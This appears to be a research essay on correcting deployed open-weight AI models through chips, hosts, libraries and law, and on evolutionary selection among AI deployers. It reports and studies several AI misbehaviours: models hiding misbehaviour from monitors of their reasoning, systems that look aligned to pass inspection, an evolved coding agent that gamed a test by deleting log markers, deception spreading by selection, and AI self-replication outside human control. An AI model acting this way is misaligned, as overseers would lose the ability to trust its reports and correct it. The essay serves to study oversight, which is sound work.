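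Safety behaviour can still weaken, as Tse and colleagues warned. Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher was a version of GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI has not published, so it had to be retrained through a service that OpenAI could inspect. But a provider cannot rely on screening the training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) explains that tools which catch openly harmful examples can entirely miss harmless ones that also weaken safety. The provider has to test the finished model, ideally on the kind of work the customer wants it for.

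A hosting company can also control some open models. Fireworks, for example, can inspect or replace the customised models on its servers even though it did not develop the originals. But a customer who rejects the change can fine-tune the public base again somewhere else. With a closed model, the customer would have to start from a different base and might lose abilities that only the closed model has.

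## Can chips, cloud hosts and model libraries serve as points of correction?

The developer of an open model cannot recall it, but many copies pass through other companies before reaching users. Every copy runs on chips that some company made and sold. Often a hosting company downloads the weights from a library such as Hugging Face and runs the model for its customers in a data centre. If one of these businesses refused to support a faulty version, it might correct copies that the developer cannot reach.

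### The case for computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing power has properties that data and algorithms lack. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy a file. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. Its supply is also very concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on advanced chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

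Governments were already acting on this idea. In October 2022 the United States barred Chinese organisations from buying the chips most relevant to AI, and updated the rules a year later. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached by early 2024. A later administration revoked the order, and a proposed rule requiring cloud companies to report on foreign customers never took effect.

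The argument works best for training, which occupies one large cluster for weeks or months. Running models uses more computing power in total, as Sastry and colleagues point out, because so many people use them. But that total is split into many small pieces. A regulator who can measure each piece still can't tell which version of a model is running, because a flattering answer takes about as many operations as a plain one. Fine-tuning away a safeguard would also take far less computing power than any threshold designed for new leading models.

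Even very large models no longer require a data centre. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, and Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that it runs on two Mac Studio desktops. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 408 gigabytes. Two desktops can serve a small office, which is enough to keep a variant in existence, but spreading it to a million customers as a service takes servers.

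Smaller models are less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a general capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. People who want the strongest open models at a reasonable speed will mostly keep renting them from someone with better hardware, so hosts are useful points of correction for as long as this difference in capability lasts.

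The table compares the layers. Its times are rough judgments, counted from when someone with the power to act decides to act.

| Layer | Concentration | Who could order a change | Effect on copies already running | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | A few companies | Governments of the countries where they operate | None | Years |
| Data centres | Three large cloud companies outside China, many smaller operators | Governments and operators | Stops everything a customer runs, good or bad | Hours |
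| Hosts and routing services | 131 hosts on OpenRouter | Governments, hosts, sometimes the developer through its licence | Replaces or withdraws one version | Hours to days |
| Model libraries | One dominant library | Governments and the library | None, but new downloads from that library stop | Hours to days |
| Local machines | Very dispersed | Mainly the owner | Complete, if the owner acts | No upper limit |

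### What chip controls can change

A limit on chip sales restricts how much computing power people can add but doesn't affect the chips they already own. Even a change to the chips' design would spread slowly. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, nobody retires old ones, and from today every new chip can block a banned model from running. After one year half of all chips would have this feature, and after three years seven-eighths would. Meanwhile, users could still run the banned model on older chips.

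Scarcer chips could still give humans more time by lengthening generations. If a shortage stretched the gap between a developer's releases from three months to six, and each release still made flattery more common by the same amount, flattery would increase half as fast. But users would keep choosing among existing models as quickly as before, and generations that consist only of fine-tuning would hardly slow down because fine-tuning needs so little hardware. Chip controls therefore mainly affect new base models, which helps against dangerous new abilities but much less against a trait already in circulation.

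US export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from releasing strong open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

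Moonshot may have trained K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers containing GB300s and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denies. Just Security considers the distillation charge technically weak, partly because Fable had been available only briefly, so the claim about chips also deserves some caution.

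If that claim is right, the hardware was less excludable and less detectable than the theory requires. Moonshot could use some of the chips without bringing them into China, and the White House accused it only after the model had appeared. A seller can keep a chip out of a country without stopping customers there from using it, because they can rent computing power from abroad.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken advanced chips to China, more than four years after the first export controls. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang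 meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, but control is less concentrated further down the chain, where server makers, distributors and data-centre operators in many countries handle the chips between TSMC's factories and the final user.

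The testimony shows that smuggling happens, but not that the controls achieve nothing. Without them, Chinese companies might have trained better models sooner, though nobody can observe that alternative. The controls may also be weakening the concentration they rely on. When DeepSeek released its main model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their own hardware the same day, according to Sharma. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that some commentators feared the controls would speed up China's work on its own chips, while others answered that China had begun that work long before.

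### Hosts and the data centres beneath them

A hosting company knows which model it is running, can test it, and can replace it for all its customers at once. OpenRouter counted 131 companies running models on its platform by November 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. Some of them serve closed models, and a few may carry most of the traffic. Even all 131 would be far fewer to contact than the businesses and people who use their services.

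By the earlier arithmetic, one correction every four weeks can hold back a variant that gains on its rivals at 0.3 per week only if each correction reaches about 70 per cent of the variant's copies. Willing hosts could plausibly reach that share for a large open model that few people run themselves. But if some hosts refuse every correction, the variant keeps spreading among their customers, and people who liked the uncorrected version know where to find it.

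About one new host also appears each week, judging by OpenRouter's net growth over the year, so a list of companies that had agreed to install repairs would soon be out of date. Anyone with enough servers can download the old weights and start serving them, and a customer can move to the new host as easily as to any other.

A developer can gain some influence over hosts through its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Sharma. Moonshot presumably wants a share of their revenue, but a developer could use such an agreement to require hosts to install corrections within a few days. People who upload derivatives to Hugging Face often drop licence terms, as the earlier evidence shows. The terms are easier to enforce against a large host, because it advertises the models it sells and has assets worth suing for.

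Routing services are an even narrower point of control. OpenRouter could remove a model from its own platform without the agreement of any of the 131 hosts. Customers who still wanted the model would have to find a host and connect to it directly, and many would probably choose another model from OpenRouter's menu instead because that is less work. The removal would affect only the use that passes through OpenRouter. It also depends on whether the company is willing to turn away business, since open models handle most of its tokens.

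The companies that own the machines are one level below the hosts. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market for rented computing outside China. Any of them could cut off a customer within hours. But that would stop everything the customer runs, including models without the fault, and a company that only rents out machines may not know what is on them. These companies are therefore well placed to enforce an order against a host that refuses to comply, but not to find the faulty version.

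### Libraries and local machines

When a library deletes a model, people who already have the file can keep using it, but the deletion still affects what new deployers install. Among the Ollama servers, newer software spread more through old machines leaving and new ones arriving than through upgrades. If models turn over in the same way, a library that offered only the repaired version could gradually change the population of deployed models even if existing owners did nothing.

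The gain would be slow and incomplete. At the rates measured for Ollama's software, 0.05 to 0.09 per week, the odds of the repaired version would double every 8 to 14 weeks. Someone could also re-upload the old file under another name or to another library. A library can automatically recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the fingerprint.

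A library such as Hugging Face could also use its family records to warn everyone who had uploaded a descendant of a faulty model, and attach a notice to each descendant's page. That would reach publishers whom the original developer cannot easily find. It would miss derivatives whose makers had declared no parent or the wrong one, and copies that people altered but never uploaded.

The owner of a local machine decides which models run on it. An operating system maker could in principle block a known weight file as it now blocks known malware, but it would face the same difficulty with altered copies, and owners who liked the model would object. No company in the supply chain has routine access to these machines to change the models on them. The number of these machines matters less if they are slow and few people share them, but it will matter more as better models fit on ordinary hardware.

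### How long the law takes

The fastest legal intervention so far was the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government directive received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it removed access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

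The order removed the model the same day, but correcting the fault took longer. Researchers at Amazon had found a technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

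Taking Fable 5 offline may have done very little to reduce the capabilities available to users. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the directive did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Still, a rapid order against one company has limited use if customers can get the same behaviour elsewhere, and it may push them towards models that no such order can reach.

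The US government was much slower to act on an open model. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had previously tried to introduce de facto bans on foreign open models, and that Kimi K3 revived the effort. Kratsios made his accusation several days before Moonshot published the weights, but the US government had no authority to stop a Chinese company from uploading them. Officials then considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers. The Decoder reports that the administration turned to making American models more competitive after an outcry from the technology industry.

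*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over the distillation allegations. K3's weights had been public for 80 days by then. In that time, a selection advantage of 0.04 per week multiplies a variant's odds by 1.6, and an advantage of 0.3 per week multiplies them by about 31.

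The debate was about security and competition with China, so it is an imperfect guide to how governments would treat a model with a plainly harmful trait. An obvious disaster might lead them to act within days, as they did with Fable. But opposition to a ban is likely to recur. US companies were already using Chinese open models because they were cheap, and more than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter against broad restrictions. As a model spreads, more people lose something if a government removes it, so a late correction faces more resistance than an early one.

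Congress has had more success with copies that the government itself runs. Sharma notes that the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and argues that enacted restrictions all work through government purchasing because a ban on downloads may not be lawful. The Pentagon, as a deployer, can find and delete its own copies. The order came about eleven months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, far longer than the 30 days allowed for removal.

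A much older effort to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks in the United States shows that removal can be slow and expensive when private companies own the equipment. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work was unfinished six years later, according to Sharma. Deleting a weight file costs far less than replacing a radio on a mast, but a business that has fine-tuned a model and built its software around it would also have to replace what depends on the file.

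| Legal measure | Time to decide | Time to take effect | Copies reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days from release | Same day | All copies serving customers |
| Removal of DeepSeek from the Pentagon, December 2025 | About 11 months from R1's release | 30 days allowed | Pentagon systems |
| Entity List action after Kimi K3, 2026 | None after 80 days | Not applicable | None |
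| Removal of Chinese equipment from rural networks | Not compared | Unfinished after 6 years | Part of the equipment |

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a more general power. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. As the Act defines the terms for AI systems, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while recall aims to return, disable or take out of service the copies that deployers already have. The provider of a served model can do both in one step. The provider of an open model can take down its own download page, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who had the file.

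American legislation might make intervention harder. In June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had later circulated a confidential bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test would protect developers from orders based on weak evidence. The risk from flattery would almost certainly never meet it, and the risk from a more dangerous trait that spread slowly might not count as imminent until the trait was already common.

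International rules are further off. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Disclosure could help people notice faults sooner, and noticing the fault was the slowest step in the emergencies at OpenAI and xAI. But the compact would be an agreement between governments, each of which would still need its own means of changing or removing a model.

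Beijing may have more influence than Washington over the next open models, because Chinese companies make so many of the best ones. Sharma writes that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models, though Tech Policy Press says the government is still undecided about how to balance openness against control. Such a rule could slow later generations of open models considerably. Weights already published would remain in use, but people outside China who rely on them could lose access to the developers' corrected versions and new models.

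## Are many independent deployers an uncontrolled ecosystem or many breeders?

Even when no developer, host or government can correct every copy of a model, the people who run the copies still choose which versions to keep. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether these deployers act like animal breeders or form something closer to a wild ecosystem. If they act like breeders, human preferences still steer AI, although nobody is in overall charge. In an ecosystem, harmful traits could spread whatever people prefer.

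### The domestication argument

Hendrycks argued that natural selection produces selfish behaviour, and that competition may weaken human safety measures until natural selection is a dominant force in AI development. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. They say Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including dog breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives.

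They separate the two senses using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how closely copies resemble their originals and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. A population with accurate copying and plenty of small variations is a central case. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but hardly vary.

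AI is also a marginal case. Engineers make large, planned changes, and companies borrow features from rivals, so traits spread between lineages instead of passing only from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich care most about another dimension, how far intelligent agents direct the process. People direct both the changes to AI systems and the choice among them, and the choice matters more.

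They borrow a test for domestication from biology, which is whether humans control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass as long as people decide which versions to develop, release and copy. Passing does not make a system safe, since an army could select AI for lethality, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. But a domesticated system's traits follow its breeders' wishes, and companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient products, so power-seeking should put a system at a disadvantage.

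In their view, competition need not change this. Airlines competed for passengers who wanted to fly safely, and flying became safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison works best for faults that customers notice and dislike. Users in OpenAI's trial of its flattering update seemed to like it, so competition for those users would not have removed the flattery.

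Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion about power-seeking from a different starting point. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, so selection has given them drives to do so, whereas language models produce outputs for other people and take their goals from users' prompts. This argument is about present models and leaves open how prolonged selection by deployers might change them.

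Boudry and Friederich base their concession about unsupervised copying on their account of blind selection, in which many generations of competition for computing time and money could produce selfish systems that resist being switched off.

### The objection from open weights

Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI. Tierra, an early digital evolution experiment run inside a closed environment, is an example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without a human choosing the winners, and parasites evolved among them.

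They think some current research is moving in this direction, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write an altered version, and tests the result on benchmarks. As the agents get better at coding, they also get better at altering agents. Boudry counters that human designers chose the benchmarks, two sets of programming tasks, and so still decide what counts as success. Boudry is right about the criteria, but the designers set the rule only once, and a program then applies it to select each survivor.

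Their central objection is that the domestication argument "largely presumes centralized control over replication and variation". When model weights are open, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after release. A company may favour docile models, but a platform that builds on them may favour whatever holds users' attention or gets past content filters.

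### Many breeders

Boudry published his reply in May 2026, as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette and as a longer essay on his own site. PNAS printed a condensed version in July. In the longer essay, Boudry argues that many human selectors with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of people shaped dogs and medieval crops through separate decisions, without a central programme and often without intending to breed anything. Variety among selectors may even help, because it pulls lineages in different directions, as it did with dogs, and makes one power-hungry type less likely to emerge everywhere.

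Boudry compares companies that select AI for engagement to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He attributes the harm such products do to people seeking profit rather than to blind evolution. This distinction matters more for explaining the harm than for correcting it, since a trait that many people profit from may be harder to remove than one that nobody wants.

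The argument also faces a problem within Boudry and Friederich's own framework. They describe how Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed, between deliberate breeding and blind natural selection. Many deployers who each pick a model for their own convenience also fall in between, further from deliberate breeding than a single company that decides what its next model should be like.

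In their short reply, published on 2 July 2026, Müller and colleagues did not address the many-breeders argument. They stressed that people can judge complex AI systems only by outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts this but points out that breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, he and Friederich mention in their joint paper that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes when dormant genes became active again.

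Scale makes rare failures a bigger problem for AI than for livestock, because every copy of a model has the same fault, while a dangerous bull threatens only one farm. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million. A deployer who tries 1,000 conversations before adopting it has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Ten thousand deployers who each tried 1,000 different conversations would together expect to see it ten times. Many breeders could therefore find a rare fault sooner than one, but only if they told each other what they saw.

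### When different tastes cancel out

The Price equation's selection term, the covariance between a trait (g) and the relative number of successors (w), can test the claim that diversity protects against a common direction. When several deployers choose from the same pool of models, this term is the average of their separate effects, weighted by the share of new copies that each one makes:

Cov(w, g) = a₁ × Cov(w₁, g) + a₂ × Cov(w₂, g) + …

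Here a₁ is the first deployer's share of new copies, and w₁ describes how that deployer distributes them among the available versions.

Suppose 10 per cent of assistants flatter their users. Law firms make a quarter of the new copies and avoid flattery, so only 5 per cent of their copies flatter. Companion apps make another quarter and favour flattery, so 15 per cent of their copies flatter. The other deployers have no preference, so their copies stay at 10 per cent. The two preferences cancel out, and flattery stays at 10 per cent overall, as Boudry would expect.

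If the flattering version then becomes cheaper and each group raises its share of flattering copies by three percentage points, the overall share rises to 13 per cent. The law firms still choose less flattery than the companion apps, but this difference in taste does not reduce the effect of price.

The overall direction of change is also easier to predict when there are more deployers. Suppose shared pressure raises the flattering share by one percentage point on average, and each deployer's taste independently shifts its own share around that average with a standard deviation of five points. If one deployer chose for everyone, the probability that flattery would rise would be only 58 per cent, because that deployer's taste would usually outweigh the shared pressure. With 100 equally large deployers, individual tastes largely cancel out and the probability is 98 per cent.

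Boudry's dog breeds avoid this result because breeders keep them apart, so selecting greyhounds for speed has no effect on dachshunds. Deployers who fine-tune and keep their own models can likewise create separate lineages. But much AI use draws on a shared pool of models, as the dominance of one DeepSeek version on OpenRouter shows. Even separate lineages may not diverge much, since Laufer and colleagues found similar changes among sibling models.

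Shared pressure can also help. Nearly every deployer of a coding agent wants code that works, so thousands of independent choices should favour competent agents without any coordination. The many-breeders argument is strongest for traits like competence and for traits on which deployers have no common interest.

### Traits that nobody chose

Unwanted traits can hitchhike on a low price. If deployers choose only by price, the selection term becomes

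Cov(w, g) = b × Cov(x, g)

where x is a model's cheapness and b measures how strongly cheapness increases copying. The direction depends on the second covariance: flattery spreads if cheaper models flatter more, and declines if they flatter less.

The clearest experiment on this effect is in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Populations of 20 AI agents were given the same five-digit arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt.

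In one market, where wrong answers cost 500 units and tokens were free, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, where wrong answers were free but each output token cost one unit, average token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", which stopped the model from working through the sums. At the starting level of token use, an average agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds, but one that answered in fewer than 100 tokens could have continued indefinitely.

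The researchers never told the agents the payment rules or gave them any feedback, so the agents could not have adapted on purpose. To test whether rewriting the prompts was enough to cause the change, the researchers also replaced agents at random, with no payments. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent in those runs, although there were only ten and the rise could have been chance. Rewriting therefore does not explain the collapse in accuracy, and selection may even have overcome a tendency for rewriting to improve it.

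Charging for tokens also reduced variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, every agent in the final population descended from the same founder. In the market that punished errors, about five founding lineages survived on average.

Pilgrim and colleagues used a single pricing rule for everyone and had no customers who could leave after a wrong answer. Real buyers of arithmetic would soon notice if only 10 per cent of the answers were correct, so the result is more relevant to work that buyers can't or don't check, such as long summaries or advice. The experiment also meets Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication, because humans wrote the market's rules and could have stopped the copying at any time, but this control did not prevent a trait that no sensible buyer would want.

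Price pressure probably affects the most deployers, as the rapid spread of DeepSeek's cheap models suggests. Pressure for engagement affects fewer, mainly those whose income depends on users' attention. Pressure for speed works partly through transmission, because a deployer in a hurry may skip tests and pass on faults that retraining introduced.

Medieval farmers shared pressures such as hunger and bad weather, but a farmer in one valley could not consult a ranking of every wheat variety in Europe. *The sterile society* argues that tradition, chance, local circumstances and slow feedback once limited how strongly competition could favour any single measure of success. Modern technology removes many of these limits, and behaviour becomes more uniform. This applies to deployers who consult the same benchmarks and price lists, so comparing them to past crop breeders may make their choices look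 more varied than they are.

None of this makes power-seeking likely. Competition on price, engagement and speed favours systems that are cheap, appealing and quick to release, and it is hard to see why it would directly favour a drive for dominance. To be selected, such a drive would have to accompany another trait that deployers value.

### Breeding for intelligence

In a figure caption published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues contend that breeders selected animals and plants for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction. A cow with better milk, for example, is no harder to fence in. But people select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which the researchers believe may erode the advantage that lets humans control them.

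The claim about livestock is too strong, because people also bred many animals for tameness. Boudry and Friederich note that humans often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. The Centre itself says that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species easier to control. Cattle differ from AI in that farmers could select for both milk and tameness without one working against the other.

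A standard result for correlated traits, developed by the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, makes the disagreement more exact. If offspring fully inherit both traits, then in one generation

change in controllability = p × Var(c) + q × Cov(a, c)

where c is controllability, a is ability, and p and q are the strengths of direct selection on each. Controllability can fall even when every deployer wants it, if selection for ability is strong and abler systems are harder to control.

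For example, suppose the strength of selection is 0.1 for ability (q) and 0.02 for controllability (p), with both traits measured in standard deviations. Controllability then falls by 0.01 standard deviations per generation if the correlation between the two traits is −0.3, but rises by the same amount if the correlation is −0.1. Neither side estimates the correlation or the two strengths of selection.

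Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This refutes any claim that greater ability always reduces control. In the equation, chess programs have a covariance close to zero because they can only choose moves, so a stronger program has no access to anything that a weaker one lacks.

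Chess is a weak guide to the systems that worry Müller and colleagues. Customers will pay for agents that write software on connected computers and can find weaknesses in programs. Unlike skill at chess, that ability could help an agent get around restrictions. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also report that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness, because such systems would be more powerful.

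An agent that could escape its restrictions may still have no tendency to do so. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that evolved deception benefits something whose reproduction depends on whether the deception works, such as a moth's genes. He says a deployed language model has no such stake, because its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

That may be true of a single conversation, but it is less convincing for a lineage. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as organisms under selection that reproduce through fine-tuning and distillation. On that view, a model that misleads its evaluators into scoring it highly may well leave more successors than an honest rival. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* finds that deception spreads if it adds to reproductive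 success, even where humans allocate the computing power. Boudry's better reply is that developers retrain models they catch deceiving, which makes detected deception a disadvantage, though how well that works depends on how much deception they catch.

Almost no deployer wants an agent that ignores its owner's instructions, so selection by many deployers should favour obedience, which supports Boudry's view. But the obedience is to whoever runs the copy, and that deployer may also prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, or one that its developer cannot update or withdraw. Many breeders could therefore make AI systems easier for their owners to control but harder for anyone else to correct.

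### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides care about who controls reproduction, so the most direct evidence of an uncontrolled ecosystem would be copying that continues without a human decision. Suppose everyone stopped choosing, installing and paying for AI systems for a month. If deployers were breeders, the number of copies would stop growing and then shrink as accounts lapsed, whereas in an ecosystem some systems would keep finding machines and starting new copies. As of late 2026, AI systems can copy themselves without human help, as Müller and colleagues note, but no known population of them keeps reproducing and evolving on its own.

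An evolutionary loop requires more than copying. Rana and Singh also look for changes that persist from one copy to the next, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to an environment such as a browser or cloud service. A deployment could acquire these one at a time. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompts, skills and memory while it runs. Changes can then arise and persist without a person, although a person may still decide whether to run a second copy.

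A trait that helped a system spread while harming every deployer would be especially strong evidence of an uncontrolled ecosystem. For example, an agent might use its owner's computing budget to run extra copies that nobody requested. Flattery is weaker evidence because companies can profit from it, so breeders would produce it too. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need records of which version descended from which and who decided to copy it. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep these records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models as well as for weights.

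The dispute over intelligence needs different evidence. Researchers could measure the capability of many versions of one base model and test how readily each accepts correction or shutdown. A clearly negative correlation between the two would support Müller and colleagues, while a correlation near zero would support extending Boudry's chess example to general-purpose models. The tests would have to be hard for a capable model to recognise, or the most capable versions might only appear the most cooperative.

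Some cases may never fit either category. Biologists still dispute the boundary between domestication and merely living alongside humans, as rats and pigeons do. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, largely accept a critic's charge that the definition they defend removes this boundary. An AI model could spread similarly, as the default in a popular software package. Its users would never have chosen it, and the package's maker might have picked it years earlier for reasons that no longer apply. The maker could still change the default for new installations, but would first have to learn that the model had a fault.

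## Can a central controller select the wrong traits?

A correction that quickly reaches every copy is useful only if it is right. If a developer misjudges which systems behave well, the developer removes good ones along with bad ones, and loses more good ones when the correction reaches more systems.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Lo and Zhao include such misjudgments in their model of humans and AI evolving together. Inspectors try to tell aligned systems, which spend some of their resources helping humans, from self-directed ones, which spend everything on replicating themselves. A system that fails inspection loses a share π of its successors, for instance because humans give it less computing power. The inspectors misjudge a share ε of each kind.

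In the example below, helping humans reduces a system's successors by 10 per cent (c), appearing aligned reduces them by 15 per cent (d), and replicating outside human control reduces them by 20 per cent (e). Inspectors are wrong 10 per cent of the time (ε). The table shows how many successors each type leaves, relative to a system with no reductions or penalties.

| Type | Formula | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
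|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant (helps humans) | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display (self-directed but looks aligned) | 1 − d | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape (replicates outside human control) | 1 − e | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems outgrow all the others only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A weaker penalty hurts self-directed systems less than helping humans would, so they do best by ignoring it. The lower limit is slightly above the 10 per cent loss from helping because inspectors miss some self-directed systems and wrongly punish some compliant ones.

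The upper limit on the penalty comes entirely from wrongful punishment. Complying disadvantages a system by five percentage points less than pretending to comply, but a compliant system still fails one inspection in ten, while one that pretends always passes. Once the penalty exceeds 0.556, compliant systems lose more from these mistaken failures than they gain by not pretending.

By the same formulas, if inspectors were wrong less than about 5.6 per cent of the time, even a complete ban on systems that fail would favour compliance. No penalty would favour compliance if inspectors were wrong more than 27 per cent of the time, or if appearing aligned carried a disadvantage of 11 per cent instead of 15. A controller with a poor test therefore gains more from improving the test than from punishing failure more harshly.

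Developers have already seen systems learn to pass inspection without behaving better. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment that penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

The model's numbers are only illustrative, and the harm from an excessive penalty can build up slowly. At a penalty of 0.9, display systems gain on compliant ones at a rate of 0.037 per generation, so the ratio of display systems to compliant ones doubles about every 19 generations, or almost five years if each generation lasts three months. The model does not include the possibility that a developer could discover the pretence in that time and retrain the systems.

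### Accurate tests of the wrong thing

In their work on how fast populations adapt, Lo and Zhao study agent-directed evolution under an evaluator that measures precisely but has the wrong target. The evaluator keeps whichever altered version of the agent is closest to that target. Their Theorem 5 shows that the agent approaches the wrong target at the same long-run rate as it would approach the right one. Trying more versions in each generation gets the agent there sooner but doesn't reduce the final error.

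In the earlier numerical example, the best behaviour moved from 0.40 to 0.60. If the evaluator aimed at 0.50 instead of 0.60, growth regret would fall to a quarter of its initial value and stay there. If it aimed at 0.30, regret would end up at 2.4 times its initial value, even though the evaluator's own scores would improve in every generation.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. One descendant got a perfect score on a test meant to detect fabricated tool use by removing the log markers the test relied on. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model's responses more flattering, was a milder case because users' approval was partly the wrong target.

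In Lo and Zhao's model, the population eventually recovers because a few individuals already have the right behaviour and leave more successors. But if the evaluator aims at 0.50, a well-adapted minority of one in 10,000 would need roughly 450 generations to match the rest in number. If a controller had removed that minority because of its low scores, the population could not recover.

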